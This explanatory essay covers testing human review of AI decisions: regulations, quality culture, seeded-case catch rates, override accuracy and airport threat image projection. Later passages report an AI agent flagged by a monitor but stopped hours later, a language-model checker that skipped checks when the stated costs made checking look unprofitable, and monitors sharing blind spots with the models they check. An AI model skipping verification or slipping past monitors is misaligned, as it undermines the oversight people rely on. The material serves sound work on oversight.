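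An auditor compares what an organisation does with a set of criteria, so even a perfect interview would not establish that the decisions were fair. If the employer's written criteria allow the tool to deduct points for parental leave, and every reviewer applies them correctly, the auditor may well find nothing wrong.

### Monitoring the person when the model is less well tested

Medicine manufacturers have more experience with this problem because good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules require them to show inspectors that their staff can do a task reliably. In July 2025 European regulators published a draft annex on AI, written with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates.

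PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical uses, it accepts only models that do not change after training and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out large language models. Manufacturers could use language models for less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the outputs.

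Paragraph 3.3 of the draft covers models that advise a human operator. A manufacturer that tests such a model less because it expects the operator to catch mistakes must describe the operator's responsibility in writing, and should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under paragraph 10.5, the manufacturer should also keep records of the human review. For a critical process with a lightly tested model, this may mean checking every output under a written procedure.

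Brian Drapeau explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2026) that the less assurance a manufacturer has about the model, the more it needs about the reviewer. Many employers outside the pharmaceutical industry instead use the reviewer's presence as a reason to test the model less, without ever testing the reviewer.

Annex 1 of the same GMP guidelines, which covers sterile medicines, shows how strictly a manual process can be monitored. Inspectors who check filled vials for particles and cracks must requalify at least once a year, using samples with known defects. The test must take into account worst-case conditions such as line speed and fatigue, and the inspectors should have frequent breaks. Under similar rules, a recruiter would be tested at the end of a long day, with a realistic number of files to review.

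However, testing the recruiter without the software would give the wrong answer. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the software's suggestion was wrong.

Drapeau compares qualifying a reviewer to a rehearsal that manufacturers of sterile medicines must carry out. Staff perform the whole filling process with a nutrient medium in place of the drug, and if microbes grow in it, the room and the staff both fail. He would likewise qualify a reviewer only for a specific version of a system and a specific use, against criteria set in advance. If any of these changed, the employer would reassess the qualification.

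That would burden an employer whose supplier updates its model every few weeks, and it is Drapeau's opinion rather than a trial result. But racial bias in hiring models has reversed direction between generations, so a reviewer trained to watch for the old model's bias could miss the new model's.

Paragraph 4.3 of the draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how often its staff made mistakes. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured this.

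None of these paragraphs is binding yet. Consultation on the draft closed in October 2025, and the responses suggested support for allowing generative AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists questions including how much human oversight manufacturers still need once they have technical guardrails, and whether no combination of the two would be enough for some critical decisions. According to Drapeau, the annex was still a draft on 11 August 2026, and EMA's inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year.

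The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already enforced human review of AI output under an existing regulation. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The letter included a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI and cited the regulation on the quality unit's duties.

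### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. In hiring, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is the employer.

Article 4 applies to both, whatever the level of risk. As passed in 2024, it requires them to do what they can to ensure that staff who operate AI systems have sufficient AI literacy, taking into account their experience and the people the system affects. It has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission says in its published answers on the article that companies need not measure what their employees know. In November 2025 it proposed replacing the companies' duty with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage literacy. Employers should check the amended wording before they treat the original duty as current.

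Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include tools that select job applicants, assess most people's creditworthiness or help to decide on public benefits. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
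- override or disregard the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight under this article aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so it covers accurate scores that discriminate, which a rule about errors would miss. But the provider only has to make these actions possible. A hiring tool with a stop button could satisfy the last item even if every recruiter knows that pressing it would end their career.

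Under Article 26(2), an employer that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter whose manager forbids overrides plainly lacks authority. It is less clear whether a recruiter with 500 files a day lacks support, because "support" could reasonably include time, but the employer can argue that it does not. The article also does not require the employer to test whether the recruiter finds anything wrong. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

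Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to hiring, credit and benefits systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. The EU postponed both dates, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 according to *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers. A European employer can therefore still assign an untrained reviewer to a hiring tool without breaching Article 26(2), although other laws already apply.

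### Data protection and insurance law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so whether the restriction applies can depend on what counts as human involvement. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The score may still count as one even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

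In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers oversight meaningful only when the operator can influence the outcome. Its examples of failure include the Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides and the Robodebt staff whose targets rewarded volume. Although the paper is an explanation rather than a law, and the EDPS supervises only the EU's own institutions, the test is useful for any employer.

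The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 takes a similar approach. Its provisions on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) judges involvement by what happens in practice, and looks for reviewers with the authority, discretion and competence to alter a decision. It counted the hiring manager's red-file rejections as solely automated because the review was cursory, even though the manager had been trained and given instructions.

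An employer in that position can either make the manager read the red files or accept that the software is deciding and provide the safeguards that UK law then requires. Under those safeguards, the employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The second option may serve applicants better than a reviewer in name only, because they at least learn that they can object.

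Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to review a case individually before the insurer denies a claim or a request for treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. "Any other source" includes a nurse's summary or a colleague's opinion as well as software, so an insurer cannot avoid the law by arguing that its tool is not AI.

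Signing denials in batches at 1.2 seconds each could hardly count as individual review. But the law sets no minimum time, and a proper review costs an insurer much more than a quick one. If doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials that ProPublica attributed to Cigna, the work would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100. Insurers therefore have a strong incentive to test how short an "individual review" courts will accept.

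### Training, authority, time and testing

| Text | Must the reviewer have training? | Authority? | Enough time? | Must anyone test the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001:2026 (voluntary) | Competence and awareness | Management assigns it for relevant roles | Only as part of "resources" | No specific test |
| Draft Annex 22 (not in force) | Yes, and the employer monitors it | Responsibilities defined, authority to override not mentioned | Not mentioned | Performance monitored when model testing is reduced |
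| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) (postponed) | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as "support" | No |
| UK law and ICO guidance (in force) | Competence | Yes, with discretion | No fixed amount, but a glance is not enough | Actual practice decides |
| Arizona HB 2175 (in force) | Must be the medical director | Yes, with independent judgement | Not mentioned | No |

The two right-hand columns are much weaker than the others for practical reasons. Legislators can write one rule on reviewers' authority that fits every workplace, but any fixed review time would be too long for some files and too short for others. Testing reviewers also requires agreement on the right answers. Vial inspectors can practise on a vial that everyone agrees is cracked, but two competent reviewers may disagree about a hiring rule that disadvantages women.

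Still, a lawmaker could require each employer to set and justify its own time limits, or to test reviewers at least on problems that nobody disputes, such as a refusal based on an invented job offer. Without such duties, an employer can comply with most of these texts by training a doctor or recruiter well and giving them full authority, even if they have no time to use it.

### Whether anyone can require a culture

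Requiring people to have a quality culture seems close to a contradiction, because the term refers to how they behave when nothing compels them. A team that reads its files properly in the week of an audit hasn't shown that it does so the rest of the year. The defence of the new ISO clause is that leaders can create conditions in which good habits form.

Research in the pharmaceutical industry gives this defence some support. Patel, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Culture Survey Report*, describe an anonymous worldwide survey by the Parenteral Drug Association, a professional body for makers of injectable medicines. They wanted to know whether the way people behaved about quality was related to features of a site's quality system that an outsider could check. It was, regardless of where in the world the site was. The features that served best as stand-ins for culture were:

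- managers telling staff that quality is everyone's responsibility;
- formal improvement targets for the site;
- clear criteria for feedback and coaching;
- quality on the agenda of at least half of all-hands meetings;
- data on preventing errors.

Management can order every item on that list, and an auditor can verify most of them. But the survey cannot show that ordering them would change how people behave, because sites where people already care about quality may hold more meetings about it, and respondents who liked their workplace may have rated everything generously. The list also becomes less informative once a certificate depends on it, because any company can add a slide about quality to every second meeting just to get certified.

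Executives in the survey were more optimistic about their company's quality culture than respondents in general, so auditors who spend most of their time with management may get too favourable a picture. Boeing is the best-documented example of this gap.

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to convene an expert panel on safety at aircraft manufacturers that certify part of their own work. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews. In its final report, published in February 2024, the panel found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had policies, training and reporting channels, but many employees could not explain their part in them, and the procedures kept changing. Some interviewees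 doubted that the reporting system would protect them from retaliation.

Those interviewed included Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. Their position is close to that of a reviewer whose employer wants approvals. Boeing had reorganised their unit's management to make them more independent. The panel thought this was an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

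Boeing is one company, and interviews cannot establish how many of its employees shared these doubts. But the case does show that a company's claim to have a certain culture is not evidence that it has one. It also suggests that a regulator could help by forbidding managers to set the pay of the people who check their work. No rule can make engineers believe that objecting is safe, but with this one in place they can see whether anyone suffers for objecting.

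DQS's *ISO 9001:2026 veröffentlicht* (2026), a certifier's statement from publication day, quotes an auditor who calls the new edition a turning point because it finally makes such "soft" factors part of the standard. It is much too early to tell whether the auditor is right, because the edition is less than three months old and most certified organisations have yet to adopt it. A fair test would compare staff behaviour before and after adoption with staff behaviour at similar organisations that had not yet adopted the edition.

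### The reviewer's written role

An employer can meet many of these expectations, and cover what they leave out, with a two-page description of the reviewer's job. It should name the system and version, the decisions the reviewer is responsible for and the information the reviewer must see before deciding. It should also specify the training and list the system's known faults, because a reviewer told only to "review carefully" has nothing specific to look for.

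The most useful part is a set of instructions on when to override, which the European professionals in the discrimination experiment had asked for. For the invented benefits office, they might look like this:

| What the reviewer finds | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| The file does not support a ground for refusal | Overrides, and decides the case from the file |
| The output relies on an irrelevant fact, or one the office has no right to use | Overrides, and decides without that fact |
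| The facts are right, but refusal would defeat the rule's purpose and the rules allow discretion | Overrides, and records the purpose |
| The same, but the rules allow no discretion | Holds the refusal and escalates |
| There is too little information or time to judge | Does not approve, and asks for what is missing |
| The monthly report shows a gap between groups | Escalates, without adjusting the next few cases |
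| The result seems wrong, but the reviewer can find no reason in the file or the rules | Asks a colleague, and does not override on instinct alone |

The woman who missed her appointment because the building had no lift falls under the third row if the office may accept a good reason for absence, and under the fourth if it may not. Under the last row, a reviewer with only a vague unease asks a colleague, so that the concern is considered but one person's instinct doesn't decide the case. Some people will find this too cautious, since such unease can be the first sign of a real injustice. But the professionals in the European experiment brought their own preferences about gender and nationality to their decisions, and an unrestricted right to override would have allowed those preferences to affect the outcomes.

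The document needs a separate paragraph on the reviewer's authority. The reviewer can override the software without a supervisor's permission, and the office asks for reasons for approvals as well as overrides, so that agreeing with the software is not the easier choice. Someone without a production target sets the reviewer's pay and appraisal. The document also names the person who receives concerns and the deadline for an answer.

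Employers should define what a reviewer's signature means. A reviewer can honestly sign "I have read the evidence for each ground of refusal." Signing "This decision is correct and fair" would make the reviewer answerable for the model, the rules and the building without a lift, which the reviewer does not control. The narrower statement also makes it safer to report a fault later, because the reviewer does not have to admit to having signed something false.

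Time is the hardest item to write down because it costs money. Suppose reading a 30-page file and checking the draft takes 20 minutes. A reviewer can then handle 22 cases in a 7.5-hour day, so an office with 500 cases a day needs 23 reviewers, compared with ten if each handled 50. If the office cannot afford 23, it can have reviewers read only the refusals and let the software approve payments alone, with occasional checks. With 150 refusals a day, that takes seven reviewers, and the people with the most to lose from a mistake still have their files read properly.

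## How to test whether a review step works

An office could adopt this job description, hire all seven reviewers and still not know whether they catch unfair refusals. An article on the legal news site Mondaq distinguishes three things people call a "control". A stated control is a sentence in a policy, such as "a trained officer reviews every refusal". An operating control is what makes that sentence true in practice: the officer's training, the documents on the screen, the time to read them and the freedom to reject the draft. Evidence of operation is the record that the officer did the review.

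An office whose officers approve refusals without reading them has no operating control, even if it has a policy and a log full of approvals. When an officer reviews refusals carefully but the employer keeps no records, the control operates but nobody can verify it.

A signature and timestamp on an approval show only that somebody used the officer's account at that time. They do not show which pages were open, whether the officer read them, or whether the officer would have objected to a bad refusal.

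Financial auditors have dealt with the problem of testing reviews for longer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, warns in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that checking that a management review was signed off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Auditors are also not allowed to infer that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts, since there may have been none to catch.

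Auditors therefore test both the design of a review and its operation. The design is sound if a competent person with enough authority would catch a serious error by following the procedure. An employer can often check this in an afternoon. For example, if the screen shows the model's summary but not the file, even a careful officer can't notice that the summary left out "on a good day". To check the operation, auditors can pick some past reviews, repeat the analysis with the information the reviewer had, and compare the results.

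### Catch rates on seeded cases

An employer can test a review step by placing cases with known problems, called seeded cases, in the review queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends this test for people who review the work of AI agents at the companies that build them. Testers have already planted failures to see what those companies' automated monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind the monitors.

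According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. An employer therefore needs results from its own review queue.

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded cases, a rate of 75 percent. With so few cases, luck can shift the result a good deal, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 84 percent. If the office had set a pass mark of 80 percent, it could not tell whether its reviewers had passed. If they caught 180 of 240, the interval would narrow to between 69 and 80 percent. The office should set the pass mark before the test, because once it has seen the result it may decide that 75 percent is good enough.

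An average can also hide a kind of problem that reviewers always miss. Suppose 45 of the 60 cases contained an invented fact and the other 15 were accurate but unfair, like the refusal of the woman who could not reach her appointment. Reviewers who caught every invented fact and none of the unfair refusals would still score 75 percent. The office should report each kind of problem separately, even though the interval for 15 cases is wide.

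The test needs to include sound cases alongside the seeded ones, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every seeded case. The office can then count false alarms and calculate d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells flawed cases from sound ones, separately from how readily they object.

### What overrides show

Employers usually have override figures already, and these can at least set an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and reviewers override 20 decisions, they catch only 40 percent of the errors even if every override is right.

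| Share of overrides that are right | Errors corrected, out of 50 | New errors | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 75% | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 25% | 5 | 15 | 60 |

When half the overrides are right, there are as many errors after review as before it. The override rate is 2 percent in every row, so an employer also needs to know override accuracy, the share of overrides that are right.

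Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The researchers compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with an estimate of what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share. When overriding, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Both groups overrode at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have identified the better judges.

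The better judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

Override accuracy is hard to measure because some outcomes never happen. A court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. An employer can set up a similar comparison by assigning files to reviewers at random. That comparison would still measure only how accurate the predictions were, so someone else would have to judge whether an accurate decision wronged the applicant.

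A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of medication alerts, depending on the study. Most people blame the alerts, but the paper treats each override as useful information about what an expert would do for that patient. Either reading could be right in a given hospital, and only checking the patients' records would show which.

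People may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment with 292 participants in which people were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations.

### Time, first judgements and agreement

Time per case is mainly useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be adequate. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors leaves no time for a proper review, but a longer time may include minutes spent on something else. Faster review isn't necessarily worse or better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully,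 which a manager tracking only time and confidence would have missed.

The test is more informative if the employer records the reviewer's judgement both before and after showing the AI's answer. Suppose reviewers initially object to 40 of 50 seeded refusals, but maintain only 25 of those objections after seeing that the software recommends refusal. They recognise the problem in 80 percent of cases but act on it in only 50 percent. More training in recognition would do little about the 15 objections they dropped. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments suggesting that decisions can depend strongly on when people see the AI's assessment and whether they must state their own judgement.

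This measure can mislead if reviewers click anything on the first question just to reach the AI's answer. Seeded cases expose that habit, because those reviewers' first answers will be no better than guesses.

The same precaution applies to whoever writes the test's answer key. In an experiment described in the Hindustan Times piece, crowdworkers who saw an AI's suggestions chose labels closer to those suggestions, and the same model appeared to perform better when researchers scored it against those labels. A panel that sees the software's answers while deciding the correct ones could likewise inflate the software's score.

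Agreement between reviewers looks impressive whenever nearly everything gets approved. If two people each approve 98 percent of outputs at random, without reading them, they agree in

$$0.98^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.9608$$

or 96 percent of cases. If two real reviewers with the same approval rates agree in 97 percent, they have covered less than a quarter of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. It is more useful to ask how often one reviewer flags a case that the other flagged. Even then, they may share a bad standard.

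### What happens after an objection

Pistillo and colleagues divide the response to a problem with an AI agent into three delays: from the agent's action to the automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. It would have met a target for prompt review while the agent was still running.

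The time to resolve an escalation should therefore run until someone has repaired the fault and dealt with its effects on people. An average over closed concerns can still mislead because it excludes those still open, even if they have been open for six months. The employer should therefore also report the age of its open concerns, especially after a surge. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of a company that receives 5,000 flags when its staff review about 50 a week. At that pace, the backlog would take almost two years to clear.

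Comparing each group's outcomes before and after review can show whether reviewers treat groups differently. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, and the reviewers approve 58 men and 30 women. The women's selection rate has fallen from 67% to 52% of the men's, so the reviewers have widened the gap.

Research does not settle whether reviewers usually widen or narrow gaps between groups. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a sentencing study in which race was one predictor of when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. It also cites a systematic review that found little evidence of disparate racial impact overall, but few good studies. An employer therefore has to check its own figures and then the files behind them, because reviewers may have had good reasons for some of the changes.

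### Fake weapons in real baggage

Airports have long used seeded cases. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image, so that the test doesn't distract from a real weapon. The fakes also make threats appear more often, which should counter people's tendency to miss rare items.

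*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examined whether the resulting scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. The data included about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with fakes in roughly 3 percent of bags. They also included almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who were better at spotting fakes also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in their scores was associated with almost 50 percent higher odds of detecting the real item.

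However, screeners scored higher on the fakes than in the covert tests, where the average was 79 percent. A screener who catches 90 percent of projected weapons will probably catch a smaller share of real ones. Pistillo and colleagues also expect seeded tests to overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

Judging one person takes many fakes. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, as opposed to luck. If a test has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

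$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

In the first six months, 93 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 fakes per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 357.

By the final six months, reaching even 0.7 took 189 fakes, because most screeners now scored so high that it was hard to tell them apart. They may have become more skilled or simply learned to recognise the images, and it was impossible to tell which from the data. Some fakes were also easier to spot because they looked wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other items in about one image in six. The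 effect was small. Without it, the miss rate would have risen from 11.7 to an estimated 12.8 percent.

A benefits reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, 3 percent of them seeded, would need 106 working days to see 159 seeded cases. The exact number would depend on how much the reviewers vary, but an employer clearly should not discipline anyone over a dozen test cases. It can measure a whole team much sooner.

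### Why unfair decisions are harder to plant

Unlike a test with a gun in a bag, a seeded case based on the rule requiring five years' unbroken employment has no agreed answer. A panel can help by judging each proposed case before the test. It needs both an official, who may know whether a letter quotes a rule accurately, and a claimant, who knows whether anyone could follow the letter's instructions. Only cases on which the panel agrees should count towards the catch rate. For a contested case, the employer can instead score whether the reviewer noticed the conflict and sent it to someone with the authority to settle it.

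The cases a panel agrees on are likely to be the obvious ones, so the catch rate will probably overstate how well the reviewers perform. The panel may also miss the same problems the reviewers miss.

Reviewers also learn to recognise the kinds of cases used to test them. After seeing three seeded cases in which an applicant couldn't reach an upstairs office, they will look for missing lifts and may overlook a case in which an interpreter never came. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its fake images every year. An office can draw new cases from complaints and successful appeals, with the details changed.

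Seeded cases can also harm real people. An airport can delete a fake gun from the screen, but a reviewer who has read an invented fraud allegation about a real claimant may remember it. So employers should invent the whole claimant and stop the system from sending any letter or payment. Even then, each test delays a decision for someone who is waiting. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. This could show whether they stand by a correct objection, but it needs the same safeguards.

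In independent re-review, a second reviewer decides a random sample of finished cases without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's. This requires no invented cases and may reveal problems that nobody thought to plant. However, a sample can miss rare problems. If the second reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 refusals, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, or 60 people in a year with 6,000 refusals. Re-review also will not reveal an injustice if both reviewers apply the same unjust rule.

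Appeals bring in people who have a strong reason to question that rule. Successful appeals also give a minimum error rate. If an office refuses 1,000 people, 40 appeal and 30 win, at least 3 percent of its refusals were wrong. The 75 percent success rate does not apply to the other 960 people, because some had weak cases and others were too ill or discouraged to appeal.

### When reviewers fail the test

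An office whose reviewers miss problems should find out why before choosing a remedy. It can give them similar cases with no deadline and without the software's answer. If they then catch the problems, they already had the knowledge, and the cause is probably the workload or what the screen shows them.

Retraining makes sense if reviewers still miss the test cases. The EU requires extra training for baggage screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, although the rule is not evidence that the training works. In the spacecraft experiment, practice with an automated aid's failures helped people catch the kind of failure they had practised. The main objection to retraining is that it is the easiest remedy for a manager to order, whatever the cause, and it blames the reviewer. The office should retest with new cases, since reviewers may score better on the old ones because they remember them.

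If time is the problem, the office can give each reviewer fewer cases. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The office would then have to hire more reviewers or leave some cases unreviewed. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* says that, under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, a person must assess every individual decision for human involvement to count, so spot checks are not enough. An office that reviews only refusals may therefore have to treat its other significant decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards.

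Aggregate audits can supplement the reading of individual files but can't replace it. They can reveal patterns that individual reviewers cannot see. In recruitment, Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO expects employers to test regularly and to review bias monthly. But an audit finds a pattern only after the software has produced it, when people have already lost jobs or payments. It also misses unfairness to any group that the employer doesn't record.

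AI can help reviewers, and seeded tests of AI checkers are promising. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. That is a bad sign for a benefits office, where the only error may be a missing appeal deadline or a dropped "on a good day". Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined systems might also raise too many for a reviewer to check.

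AI checkers can also skip checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed drafts that might contain a planted wrong figure. In almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where the costs stated in its instructions made checking worthwhile. An employer who understated the cost of a missed error could unknowingly cause the model to stop checking.

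The main objection to AI assistance is that the checker may share the blind spots of the model it checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this in software security, by dividing the share of errors that escape by the share that would escape if the two models failed independently. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5 percent of claims, and a checker misses 20 percent of errors that someone else planted. If their failures were independent, 1 percent of all claims would slip through as wrong refusals. If the checker misses 60 percent of the model's own errors, the figure is 3 percent:

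$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.20} = 3$$

A ratio well above 1 means the checker provides much less protection than its test score suggests. Ghanem's claim that related models fail together across building, defending and testing software is still a hypothesis, although measurements on pairs of models are consistent with it. An employer can calculate the ratio for its own tools and recalculate it whenever either model changes.

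Automation can be narrowed to exclude the decisions that reviewers cannot check well. Ghanem would set the limits by how serious and reversible an error is, how quickly someone must decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the inputs. A benefits office could let the software approve routine payments but stop it from drafting refusals, so that an officer starts each refusal from the file. Ghanem argues for this scheme without trial evidence, and giving people more discretion can make decisions worse. In the bail study, judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates.

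The last option is to stop using the tool, which is also where Green's proposal leads if an agency cannot show that its oversight works. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as manual processing while developers repair the system. Stopping is easiest to justify when errors are serious and hard to undo. But a sudden return to manual work can leave claimants waiting months for money, and the officers who take over may have prejudices of their own. The office should put the same seeded cases through the manual process to find out whether claimants are better off.
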